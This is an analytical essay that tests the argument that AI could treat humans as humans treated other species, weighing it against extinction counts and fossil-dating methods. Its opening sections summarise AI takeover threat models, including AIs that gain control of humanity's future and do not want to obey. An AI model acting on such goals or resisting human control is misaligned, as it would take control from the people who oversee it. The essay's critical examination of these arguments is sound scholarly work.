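# Do more intelligent species typically drive less intelligent ones to extinction? The human record and what it can support

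## The claim and what it would take to show it

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to humans, the most intelligent species on Earth. Many other animals have died out since humans spread across the planet, and the warning is that machines more intelligent than humans might do to people what people did to those animals. The strong form of the claim is that more intelligent species typically drive less intelligent ones to extinction. A species goes extinct only when its last member dies. Wolves vanished from Britain centuries ago, but the species survives elsewhere. Decline, local disappearance and absorption into another species by interbreeding are all different outcomes from extinction, though popular versions of the claim tend to conflate them.

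Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has stated the strong form of the claim bluntly. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct "because we were smarter than them" and had other plans for their habitat and horns, not because humans hated rhinos. Tegmark went further in an interview with the Swedish broadcaster SVT, according to *Expert says that AI could wipe out the human race* (2023), a tabloid wire story in the Jamaica Gleaner. It reports that Tegmark said humans had already exterminated about half of all other species, and argued that the same could happen to humans once AI is smarter.

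These examples are weaker than they look. The West African black rhino was a subspecies, and its species survives in eastern and southern Africa. Tegmark's essay also mentions "the other 83%" of wild mammals that humans have killed off, but that figure is an estimate of the decline in their total mass, and most of the species could still survive after such a decline. No count of documented extinctions comes anywhere near half of all species.

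The essay mentions mammoths in passing, but they are part of a much better body of evidence, the Late Quaternary extinctions. This wave of losses spanned roughly the last 130,000 years, with most in the last 50,000. It hit megafauna hardest, usually defined as animals with an adult weight of at least 44 or 45 kg. Northern Eurasia and North America lost their mammoths. The Americas lost the ground sloths, some as heavy as elephants, and Australia lost giant marsupials such as *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed more than two tonnes. New Zealand's moa, flightless birds whose largest species stood taller than a person, disappeared soon after Polynesians settled the islands about seven centuries ago. People arrived in many of these places at around the time the animals vanished, but the climate was also changing in many of them, so researchers still argue about the cause.

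### Extinction or loss of control

Most writers who use the comparison claim less than Tegmark does. The underlying worry predates the comparison with animals. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with animals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the gorilla as his main example. Announcing the book, the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised the idea that humans now have more say than the animals do over what becomes of many species, and that a machine superintelligence would come to have the same kind of say over humans. Humans could still fare well if their fate depended on a machine.

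Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the "gorilla problem" in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". But Russell defines the problem as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside far more intelligent machines, which is a milder concern than extinction. General commentary has kept this milder version. Campanella (2024) says the gorillas' ancestors brought about their own marginalisation.

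Two other philosophers made similar arguments in 2020. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a book extract published in Nautilus, Toby Ord observed that humanity can choose its future while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, and attributed this to humanity's "unique mental abilities". Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the "second species" argument its lasting name: if AIs surpass humans at the tasks by which humans control the world, and do not want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Ngo breaks the argument into the claims that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that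 they will therefore gain control of humanity's future. The claims do not include human extinction. They also rely little on the comparison with animals, since Ngo argues for the conflict of goals from the way developers train AI systems.

The research group AI Impacts mixes the two versions by using extinctions as evidence for a conclusion about loss of control. Its *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term future) opens with the premise that humans dominate other animals, "including sending them extinct", mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. The argument concludes that a cognitively superior newcomer would take control of the future from humans and that the future would lose most of its value.

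A species' future can depend partly on humans without humans driving it to extinction. Gorillas are in serious trouble, but they and chimpanzees are still alive, and the blackbird is one of Europe's most common garden birds. So far, all three are evidence against the claim that more intelligent species typically drive less intelligent ones to extinction. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that a species that survives only because another allows it may not live long, but that is a forecast about gorillas, not part of the record so far.

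Both versions of the claim are still made. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that the only example he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby (Fortune, 2025). That is a very general claim about intelligence and control, with a single exception. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Hinton predicting that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". Russell's gorilla problem was about autonomy, but he now warns of extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in February in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. These positions are consistent, because *If We Succeed* bases its case for catastrophe on very capable machines pursuing objectives that people specified badly, and uses human power over other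 species only to introduce the problem.

This also limits what a verdict on the animal record could settle. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has eleven entries, and the second species argument is one of them. Someone who found the extinction record worthless as a guide to AI would still need to assess the other ten.

### Four claims inside the strong one

The strong claim, applied to AI, has four parts that need different kinds of evidence:

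1. Humans caused many extinctions.
2. They did so because they were more intelligent than the animals that died out.
3. Extinction is the typical result when a more intelligent species meets a less intelligent one.
4. What held between humans and animals will hold between AI and humans.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next. The strong claim needs all four, so someone who is 80% confident in each, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident in the whole claim (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any of the four is false, AI may still be dangerous, but this argument gives no reason to think so. The second species argument requires less, since it can be about loss of control rather than extinction, and it needs only the case of humans rather than a general law about species.

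**Humans caused many extinctions.** This part of the claim is the closest to ordinary empirical science. It would gain support if large animals that had survived earlier climate swings of similar size died out soon after people arrived, in one place after another and at widely different dates. It would lose support if the animals were already dwindling before anyone arrived, or if the losses tracked the climate whether or not people were present. A species' last appearance date is the age of its youngest known fossil, and the last animal normally died later than that. A species that met people can therefore seem to have vanished before they came. The best-known way people might have caused extinctions is overkill, the hypothesis that newly arrived hunters killed off the megafauna, but people also burned vegetation and brought rats and cats with them, which could cause extinctions too.

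**They did so because they were more intelligent.** This claim needs its own argument, beyond evidence that humans were responsible, but Tegmark's rhino sentence moves from one to the other in a few words. One test is whether a much less intelligent newcomer would have done the same damage. If introduced species, the animals that people carried to new places, have wiped out native ones at a similar rate, the decisive factor may be that the victims had not evolved fear of the new predator or defences against it. Biologists call such victims naive prey. The claim would gain support if losses grew with the abilities of the hominins present (the species on the human branch since its split from the chimpanzees), with climate and the local animals held roughly constant.

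Even a clear result would leave room for dispute, because intelligence can contribute to an extinction in different ways. Rats could not cross an ocean without boats, which took human intelligence to build. Bostrom, in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. That describes one species outwitting another. In Tegmark's rhino example, nobody needed to outwit a rhino. Human intelligence produced the guns and the trade in horn, and the animals were in the way. When a moa walked up to a hunter because it had never seen one, it is not obvious that the hunter's intelligence contributed much to its death.

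The answer depends on what "intelligence" means. One possible measure is brain size relative to body size, which fossils preserve. A common version for mammals, the encephalisation quotient, divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body, taken as 0.12 times body mass to the power of two-thirds, with both masses in grams. Humans score about 7, chimpanzees between 2 and 3, and mice about 0.5. Neanderthals score close to modern humans, so on this measure their disappearance is hardly a case of a much more intelligent species replacing a less intelligent one. Problem solving is closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but nobody can test it in extinct animals such as ground sloths.

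The third candidate is accumulated culture, the stock of tools and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) traces human dominance to fairly small changes in the brain that let people think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and build up information over generations. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) emphasizes the last of these, noting that a lone human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If culture produced human dominance, then "smarter species win" is a misleading summary, because people with the same brains have had very different powers at different times. It seems best to use Carlsmith's loose definition of greater intelligence, being better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and to name culture separately wherever groups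 differ in one but not the other.

To show that extinction is the typical result, one has to count past cases. The set of past cases to which one compares a new case is called the reference class, and the share of them that had the outcome in question is the base rate. Suppose an island has 100 bird species and 30 die out after people arrive. The base rate of extinction is 30%. If the ten largest species are all among the 30, the base rate is 100% for those ten and about 22% for the other 90. Which base rate applies to a new case depends on which of these birds it resembles.

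The natural class for testing the claim as worded is all pairs of species that differ in intelligence and share a habitat, but this class is unlikely to support it. Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. Unless a large number of opposite cases turn up, "typically" is wrong for animals in general, and a defender has to make a narrower claim, such as one about species that out-think their neighbours by as much as humans do. The defender might consider that reasonable because nobody is worried about an AI that is only slightly cleverer than a person. But the narrower class has only one well-documented member. The hundreds of species that humans may have driven to extinction provide many examples of what happens to animals that meet humans, but only one example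 of what a highly intelligent species does.

**What held for animals will hold for humans facing AI.** Here the base rate would become a prior, the probability one gives to an outcome before considering the evidence specific to the case. This means treating humans facing AI as one more member of the class, then adjusting for whatever is unusual about them. The step is stronger if the mechanism behind the animal extinctions would also operate between machines and people. In a 2017 blog post that AI Impacts also quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested one such mechanism, which is that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. The step is weaker if the mechanism was peculiar to animals, as it would be if most victims died because they bred slowly and did not run away. Carlsmith's main reservation is that humans can shape the AI they build,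 whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

"More intelligent" also has to be a meaningful comparison when applied to machines rather than animals. Russell rejects a single scale for AI because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program does the reverse. He expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Carlsmith sensibly answers the broader worry by noting that a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Ngo's conclusion accordingly requires AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world, which is a harder standard to meet than beating humans at particular tasks. An AI that met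 it would at least compare to humans in roughly the way that humans compared to mammoths.

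## Counting the lost species and choosing what to divide by

Over roughly the last 130,000 years, about 81% of the largest plant-eating land mammal species and about 6% of all mammal species have died out. Of all the species biologists have described, fewer than 0.1% are recorded as having died out since 1500. These figures differ mainly because each is a share of a different group of species, so anyone who wants a base rate from the animal record has to choose a denominator and defend the choice. All three figures include extinctions from any cause, so the share caused by people has to be estimated separately.

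### Mammals, large and small

The 81% comes from *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024). They counted 57 species of megaherbivores, which are plant-eating land mammals with an average adult weight of at least 1,000 kg. By 1000 AD, 46 of these species had died out. The 11 survivors were three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two large relatives of cattle.

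The count starts from PHYLACINE, a database of every known mammal species of the last 129,000 years, with corrections from newer research. Some of the corrections change the total by revising a species' estimated weight or its classification. Several extinct llamas dropped out because new estimates put their weight below the cutoff. The African forest elephant now counts as a separate species from the savanna elephant, which adds a survivor. The Sumatran rhinoceros, at 700 to 800 kg, is too light to qualify. With only 57 species in the class, adding or removing one survivor changes the extinct share by less than two percentage points, so "about four fifths" still holds.

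Lowering the weight limit adds more extinct species and many more surviving ones. Very few mammals between 1 and 9 kg died out. Svenning and colleagues count 134 extinct land mammals of at least 100 kg, 14 of which lived only on islands. Aarhus University's summary of their review, *The evidence is mounting*, gives at least 151 for 45 kg and above. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives more than 178 for nearly the same weight limit, so even the number of large mammals lost depends on whose species list one uses.

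Most mammal species are small, so including small mammals affects the fraction of species lost. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, compiled the most recent fossils or sightings of all 351 mammal species known to have died out in the last 126,000 years. They estimated that 6,065 species were alive at the start of that period, so 5.8% have died out. Historical reports document 80 of the losses, all since 1500, and the rest are known only from bones.

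The two ways of counting give very different results for the same continents. Our World in Data reproduces a count of large-mammal genera by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky. (A genus is the rank above species; lions and tigers, for example, are two species in one genus.) Andermann and colleagues count all mammal species found only in the region concerned.

| Region | Large-mammal genera lost from the region | Of these, lost worldwide | Native mammal species lost |
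|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | 7 (15%) | 15 of 1,027 (1.5%) |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | 4 (15%) | 31 of 1,268 (2.4%) |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | 28 (60%) | 40 of 595 (6.7%) |
| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | 48 (80%) | 54 of 1,055 (5.1%) |
| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | 14 (88%) | 62 of 513 (12%) |

The first column includes local disappearances, such as the loss of horses from the Americas, which survived elsewhere. Leaving out local disappearances cuts Eurasia's share by more than half and barely changes South America's.

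South America lost four fifths of its large-mammal genera but only about one in twenty of its native mammal species. Rodents and bats explain most of the gap, since they make up more than half of all mammal species and few of them died out. In Andermann and colleagues' figures, rodents lost 74 species, about 3% of the order. Elephants and their relatives lost only 15 species, but that was 88% of them.

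### Birds that nobody has found

Bird bones rarely fossilise, so a list of known extinct birds is bound to be too short. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 1,430 bird species, or 11.6% of the total, have gone extinct since about 126,000 years ago, with a 95% credible interval of 1,327 to 1,544. Nobody has found any trace of an estimated 788 of these extinct species (55%).

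They first counted the extinct birds known from fossils on 69 archipelagos, covering 1,488 islands that people settled before written records began. Then they fitted a regression that predicts this count from twelve features of each archipelago, including its area, isolation, date of human arrival and the number of scientific publications about its fossils. The number of publications was the strongest predictor, so the known record partly reflects where palaeontologists have dug.

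Cooke and colleagues used New Zealand as the benchmark because researchers think they have found all of its extinct birds, which took 343 publications. They used the regression to estimate how many extinct bird species each of the other archipelagos would have yielded after the same amount of study, then subtracted the known ones to get the number still undiscovered. They also capped each estimate so that no archipelago could have held more species than a continental area of the same size with a similar climate.

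The answer depends heavily on the form of the regression. Cooke and colleagues tried a linear model of the logarithm of the count and a type of model that statisticians usually prefer for counts. When they predicted each archipelago from the rest, the linear model's predictions were 35% too low on average and the second model's were 29% too high. The second model's errors became very large when they extrapolated, and 23% of its estimates implied more than 1,000 undiscovered extinctions on a single archipelago. They sensibly chose the linear model, which also explained more of the variation, but the narrow interval around 1,430 covers only the uncertainty within that model, not the uncertainty about which model to use.

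Comparing rival estimates gives a better sense of the uncertainty. For the Pacific alone, Cooke and colleagues estimate 875 extinctions, while earlier studies using other methods ranged from about 800 to more than 2,000. One group of methods adapts how ecologists estimate the size of a wild population. In the simplest version, if half of an island's surviving species have been found as old bones, then probably half of its extinct species have too. The highest estimate instead relied on the assumption that many islands had their own unique birds, but critics object that eruptions and tsunamis would have prevented this on some islands. Using 2,000 instead of 875 would raise the share of bird species lost worldwide to about 19%, while counting only the extinct species that have been found would lower it to under 6%.

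Several of Cooke and colleagues' assumptions lower the estimate, including that no undiscovered bird species died out on continents, and that none died out anywhere after written observations began. About one in nine therefore seems reasonable for birds, and one in twenty is very likely too low.

### The dispute over losses since 1500

The standard source for extinctions in recent centuries is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses species' risk of extinction and lists those that have died out since 1500. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) counts 989 extinct species from the list, including species that survive only in captivity or cultivation. The IUCN had assessed 163,022 species in the version used, so about 0.6% of assessed species were extinct by this count.

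Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, estimate that 150,000 to 260,000 of the roughly two million known species (7.5% to 13%) have died out since about 1500. The 2020 list they worked from had only 882 extinct species.

Their case against the Red List is strong. The IUCN had assessed all known birds and 91% of mammals, but only 1.6% of described invertebrates, and it lacked enough information to judge 27% of the invertebrates it assessed. Its assessors also wait for near certainty, because declaring a living species extinct could end the funding and legal protection that keep it alive. The Eskimo curlew, a North American wading bird, has had no reliable sighting since 1963 but is still not listed as extinct. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, 49 of 200 native invertebrate species have gone unreported for at least a century, according to *This is the way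 the world ends*, a study of Australian invertebrates, yet none is officially extinct. Some may survive, but a flea and a tick that lived only on an extinct native rat are almost certainly extinct too.

The size of the correction is much less certain. Cowie and colleagues rely on molluscs, especially land snails, because their shells outlast them. They then apply the losses to all other species, which they call "extrapolating boldly". *Extinction accounts*, a 2026 paper on the tree snails of French Polynesia, supports the direction of the correction, reporting that researchers studying shell collections have identified at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the Red List has. But the same paper shows why snails may be a poor sample of life in general. In one family of island snails, 94% of the species have died out, and another lost 52% of its species within ten years.

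Insects make up about half of all known species, so the extrapolation depends on whether they have fared like snails. The best-studied insects seem to have fared much better. Australia has 218 butterfly species found nowhere else, and *This is the way the world ends* reports no known extinction among them. Wiens and Saban find that 0.16% of assessed insect genera have died out, compared with 0.77% of assessed mollusc genera. They also found 32 insect genera in which the only species the IUCN had assessed was extinct, although other species in the genus were alive. Assessors apparently seek out extinct insects. The Red List can therefore include far too few extinct insects and still overstate the share of insect species that have died out.

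Saban and Wiens also dispute the trend. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes their analysis of 912 recorded extinctions over the past 500 years. The rate for plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and has since declined. Most of the lost species lived on islands, where introduced species did much of the damage, whereas most threatened species today live on mainlands and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens conclude that one cannot use the recorded losses to project future rates, whether higher or lower.

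One reply is that the slowdown partly reflects delay. Biologists often wait decades before declaring a species extinct, and some living species have too little habitat left to survive. Cooke and colleagues found a small decline in bird extinctions since 1939 but expect later discoveries to turn it into an increase. They cite forecasts of 226 to 738 further bird extinctions over the next few centuries. Wiens and Saban answer that delay cannot easily explain a decline lasting more than 100 years. When they added 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct, extinctions still peaked in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They also suggest that conservation has worked and that many of the most vulnerable groups had already died out.

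Much of this dispute is about two different quantities. Saban and Wiens measure the trend in recorded extinctions, mostly of well-studied animals, while Cowie and colleagues estimate a total that is mostly unrecorded. A falling trend in recorded extinctions is compatible with a large total. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, by Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, reviews both sides and, citing a 2025 response by Cowie's group, notes that unknown extinctions limit the accuracy of any estimate. The recorded figure is best treated as a minimum. The snail-based figure looks more like an upper estimate than a central one, and *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* notes that the figure's upper limit may be too high.

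Extinction rates depend on the denominator too. Biologists usually express them per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means that one species in a million dies out each year. Dividing the 882 extinctions on the 2020 Red List by two million species and 500 years gives a rate of about 0.9, but this treats every unassessed species as alive. Sceptics can use this figure to say that nothing unusual is happening, because it is within the natural range of 0.1 to 1 that *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives for fossil marine invertebrates. If we count only the species that the IUCN has assessed, the 989 extinctions give a rate of about 12. For birds and mammals, almost all of which the IUCN has assessed, Cowie and colleagues report 249 extinctions among 16,124 species, a rate of about 31. Their own estimate for all life implies a rate of 150 to 260.

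A very high extinction rate can still produce a small total if it has not lasted long. Andermann and colleagues estimate that mammals are now dying out about 1,700 times faster than 126,000 years ago. At today's rate, the 351 known losses would take about 810 years, compared with 1.75 million years at the old rate. *Forty years later*, a review of the great extinctions in the fossil record, ranks the current pace as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years, but describes the number of species lost so far as still very small. The claim that smarter species typically drive others to extinction is about what has happened to most species, so the totals are the relevant evidence, and rates matter only for forecasts.

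### The same losses over different denominators

The 46 lost megaherbivore species are 81% of megaherbivores but 0.8% of mammals. Megaherbivores made up less than 1% of mammal species before the losses, so excluding them from the calculation only lowers the share of mammal species lost from 5.8% to about 5%.

| Group | Lost | Out of | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaherbivores | 46 | 57 | 81% | 129,000 years | Svenning and colleagues |
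| Genera of mammals over 45 kg | – | – | 43% | about 130,000 years | Hatfield and colleagues |
| Birds, including undiscovered | 1,430 | 12,295 | 11.6% | about 126,000 years | Cooke and colleagues |
| Mammal genera | 155 | 1,400 | 11% | about 130,000 years | Hatfield and colleagues |
| Mammal species | 351 | 6,065 | 5.8% | 126,000 years | Andermann and colleagues |
| Species the IUCN has assessed | 989 | 163,022 | 0.6% | since 1500 | Wiens and Saban |
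| All described species, recorded losses | 882 | about 2 million | 0.04% | since 1500 | Cowie and colleagues |

The bottom rows cover a much shorter period than the others, but that explains little of the difference. About 700 known mammal and bird species died out before 1500, and adding them to the recorded losses would still leave the total below 0.1% of all described species.

Mammals lost a larger share of their genera (11%) than of their species (5.8%). Random losses would produce the reverse, because a genus dies out only when its last species does. If each species had a 6% chance of extinction, independent of the others, a genus with two species would have a 0.36% chance of disappearing. The mammal losses were far from random. Whole groups died out, including every ground sloth, and many of the lost genera had few species.

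The pattern does not hold everywhere. Among the organisms the IUCN has assessed, 0.45% of genera have died out since 1500, compared with 0.6% of species. Wiens and Saban also point out that how species are grouped into genera is partly arbitrary. Mammals average 4.7 species per genus and amphibians 14.5, so the same number of species extinctions will usually eliminate more mammal genera. A genus share is therefore a poor base rate for the extinction of a single species, and anyone quoting the continental megafauna figures should say that they are genus shares.

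Adding the continental figures together counts a genus once for every continent it lived on, and counts some surviving genera as lost. Our World in Data's five regions, added this way, give 117 losses out of 197 genera, or 59%. Hatfield and colleagues count each genus once worldwide and get 43% for large mammals. They also repeat an older figure of nearly two thirds for large vertebrates, and continent-by-continent counting may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

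### Which denominator the claim needs

Tegmark's "about half" needs the widest denominator, all species, and there even the top of Cowie and colleagues' range is only 13%.

The strong claim, as worded, covers every species less intelligent than humans, and "typically" should mean more than half of them. Most of the less intelligent species that have lived alongside humans still exist. Mammals and birds, the two groups with the most complete records, have each lost far less than half of their species, even on the highest estimate for birds.

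A defender of the claim can fairly object that a beetle in a forest canopy hardly met humans, and that the comparison should cover only species that did. This leads to smaller groups, of which a larger share has died out. The Caribbean islands lost 47 of their 92 native mammal species, according to Andermann and colleagues' figures. Since 1500, 3.1% of the land vertebrates found only on islands have died out, compared with 0.3% of other land vertebrates, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. A claim about large animals meeting newly arrived people has to use the large-mammal figures for the Americas and Australia, where most genera disappeared, rather than those for Africa or Eurasia, where most survived.

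A narrower class can mislead if it is chosen after seeing which species died. Megaherbivores make an impressive denominator partly because researchers already knew that the largest animals had suffered most. A narrower class is legitimate if it is chosen for a reason independent of the outcome, such as slow breeding or no previous contact with people, and if the new case shares that feature. It also helps to vary the size cutoff. The share lost falls from 81% of species at 1,000 kg to 43% of genera at 45 kg, and an adult human would exceed only the lower cutoff.

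For the version of the argument about losing control, the relevant figure is the share of surviving species whose future now depends on human choices. None of these fractions measures that share, because they are based on extinction counts, and populations can collapse long before a species disappears.

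## Dating the last animals and the first people

People can only have caused an extinction if they arrived before the last animal died, and both dates have to be inferred. According to Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, the argument over the extinct megafauna stalled in the late nineteenth century, partly because researchers could not put absolute ages on fossils. Radiocarbon dating revived it in the mid-twentieth century, and in the 1960s Paul Martin used the new dates to propose overkill. Dating has improved greatly since then, but Stewart and colleagues analysed 360 papers and found opinion still deeply divided.

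Because the evidence is incomplete, a species' last known appearance tends to be earlier than its extinction, while the oldest known tool or footprint normally dates from after people first arrived. Suppose people reached an island 13,000 years ago and its giant sloths died out 12,000 years ago. If the youngest sloth bone found is 13,500 years old and the oldest tool is 12,500 years old, the sloths will seem to have vanished 1,000 years before people arrived, even though they shared the island with people for 1,000 years.

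### Radiocarbon and its limit

Cosmic rays turn a little of the nitrogen in the upper atmosphere into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Plants absorb it, and animals get it from their food. As the Oxford Radiocarbon Accelerator Unit's *Radiocarbon Dating* explains, a living animal keeps replacing the carbon-14 that decays, but a dead one does not, so the amount in its bones halves about every 5,700 years. A laboratory extracts carbon from the bone, measures the fraction F of carbon-14 that remains relative to a modern standard, and calculates

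radiocarbon age = −8,033 × ln F.

A bone with a quarter of its carbon-14 left has an age of about 11,100 radiocarbon years. This age is calculated from the half-life of 5,568 years used by Willard Libby, who invented the method. Researchers know this value is slightly too low but keep it so that old and new dates remain comparable.

Radiocarbon ages then have to be calibrated, because the formula is based on a constant level of carbon-14 in the atmosphere and the actual level has varied. Researchers measure carbon-14 in samples of known age, such as tree rings, and build a curve that converts radiocarbon years into calendar years. The current curves reach back about 55,000 years (Heaton, Bard and colleagues, 2021, in *Radiocarbon*). An age of 12,000 radiocarbon years corresponds to roughly 13,900 calendar years, so comparing an uncalibrated date for an animal with a calibrated date for people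 can create a false overlap of nearly 2,000 years or hide a real one.

Contamination is harder to correct. Herrando-Pérez (2021), in *Bone need not remain an elephant in the room for radiocarbon dating*, gives the example of a 55,000-year-old sample that appears to be only 40,000 years old because 1% of its carbon is modern. After 55,000 years, only about a thousandth of the original carbon-14 is left, so the contaminant supplies several times as much carbon-14 as the bone. The same 1% would make a 12,000-year-old bone look less than 300 years too young. Contamination therefore matters much more in Australia, where most of the giant animals died out more than 35,000 years ago, than in the Americas.

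Herrando-Pérez puts the practical limit of radiocarbon dating at about 48,000 years. Higham (2015) estimated in *European Middle and Upper Palaeolithic radiocarbon dates* that as many as 70% of the oldest published dates may be too young because of contamination with modern carbon.

Most laboratories clean a bone by extracting its collagen, the main protein, as gelatin. A stricter method isolates and dates a single amino acid, hydroxyproline, which is found almost only in collagen. Ages for the same bone can differ by hundreds or thousands of years depending on the cleaning method. When Herrando-Pérez asked 132 specialists how they would treat a badly contaminated bone, 39% chose hydroxyproline and fewer than 5% chose gelatin alone. But hydroxyproline dating is slow and expensive, and about half the specialists said they usually let the laboratory choose the method.

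The choice made a large difference for the American mastodon, an extinct relative of the elephants. Earlier dates put it in Alaska and Yukon about 18,000 radiocarbon years ago. *American mastodon extirpation in the Arctic and Subarctic predates human colonization*, by Zazula, MacPhee and colleagues, redated the fossils. According to Yukon News' *The case of the time traveling bones*, varnish and handling can add modern carbon to museum bones, and the hydroxyproline (an amino acid in collagen) from these bones was more than 50,000 years old. Mastodons had left the far north long before people could have hunted them there, although they survived south of the ice sheets until about 10,000 radiocarbon years ago.

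### Methods for older remains

Luminescence dating measures how long grains of quartz or feldspar have been in the dark. Natural radioactivity in the surrounding sediment slowly pushes electrons into defects in the crystals, where they stay until sunlight releases them. In the laboratory, researchers shine light on grains kept dark since excavation and measure the glow as the electrons escape. They work out what radiation dose would produce that glow and divide it by the dose the grains received each year. A dose of 100 grays (the unit of absorbed radiation) at 2 grays per thousand years gives an age of 50,000 years.

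Uranium-series dating works well on stalagmites and corals. Uranium dissolves in water but thorium barely does, so a new stalagmite contains uranium and almost no thorium. One form of uranium then decays into thorium at a known rate, and the ratio between them gives the age, up to about 500,000 years. Bones and teeth are harder to date because they absorb most of their uranium after burial, so researchers have to estimate when it entered.

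Luminescence dates the sediment, not the animal. A river can wash an old bone into a younger layer, so the date is more convincing when the bones are still joined as they were in life. Even so, these methods have greatly changed the chronology. Wong, in *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, describes how Richard Roberts and colleagues dated sediments at 27 Australian fossil sites in 2001 and moved the country's main wave of extinctions from about 20,000 years ago to about 46,000. The new date was much closer to the arrival of people and well before the climate changes that others had blamed.

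### How long the animals outlived their last fossils

Few animals fossilise, and researchers find only a few of those that do. Palaeontologists call the resulting error in extinction dates the Signor–Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps. It can make a sudden extinction pulse look gradual, or "smeared back in time", in the words of *Forty years later*. If ten species die out in the same century, the common ones may leave fossils from that century, while the youngest fossil of a rare one may be 5,000 years older. A series of disappearances before people arrived may therefore partly reflect poor sampling.

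David Strauss and Peter Sadler worked out how far beyond the youngest fossil the true end may lie. Let n be the number of finds, R the number of years between the oldest and the youngest, and C the desired confidence. The limit is

x = R[(1 − C)^(−1/(n−1)) − 1].

*Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges* gives a simple derivation. Suppose that finds are equally likely at any time during the species' existence, and that the species survived for x years after the youngest find. One find marks the old end of the known range. Each of the other n − 1 finds has a chance of R/(R + x) of falling within that range rather than in the last x years, so the chance that they all do is (R/(R + x))^(n − 1). Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for x gives the formula.

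For 10 finds spread over 20,000 years and 95% confidence, 0.05^(−1/9) is about 1.395. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 20,000 gives a limit about 7,900 years after the youngest find. The result depends heavily on the number of finds:

| Finds over 20,000 years | 50% limit after the youngest find | 95% limit after the youngest find |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,300 years | 69,000 years |
| 5 | 3,800 years | 22,000 years |
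| 10 | 1,600 years | 7,900 years |
| 50 | 290 years | 1,300 years |

Three finds provide almost no evidence of whether a species met people. The finds also have to be independent, so twenty bones from one layer of a tar pit count as one find.

Marshall (2016), in *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges*, notes that the method depends on randomly distributed fossil layers and equally intensive collecting throughout the range. A declining species violates the first condition because it leaves fewer bones as its numbers fall. It may then have survived well past the calculated limit.

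Bradshaw, Cooper and colleagues (2012) developed a method for this situation, called GRIWM (Gaussian-resampled, inverse-weighted McInerny), in *Robust estimates of extinction time in the geological record*. It builds on a rule that McInerny and others devised for recent sightings. If ten finds span 20,000 years, they average one every 2,000 years. At that rate, the chance of going another x years without a find is (1 − 1/2,000)^x. The McInerny rule places the extinction where this chance falls to 5%, about 6,000 years after the last find.

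Bradshaw and colleagues add two steps. First, they repeat the calculation for the two most recent finds, then the three most recent, and so on, and average the results, giving more weight to the shorter, more recent series because these best reflect how often the animal was leaving fossils near the end. Second, they redo the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time shifting every date at random by an amount consistent with its measurement error, and use the spread of the results as the confidence interval.

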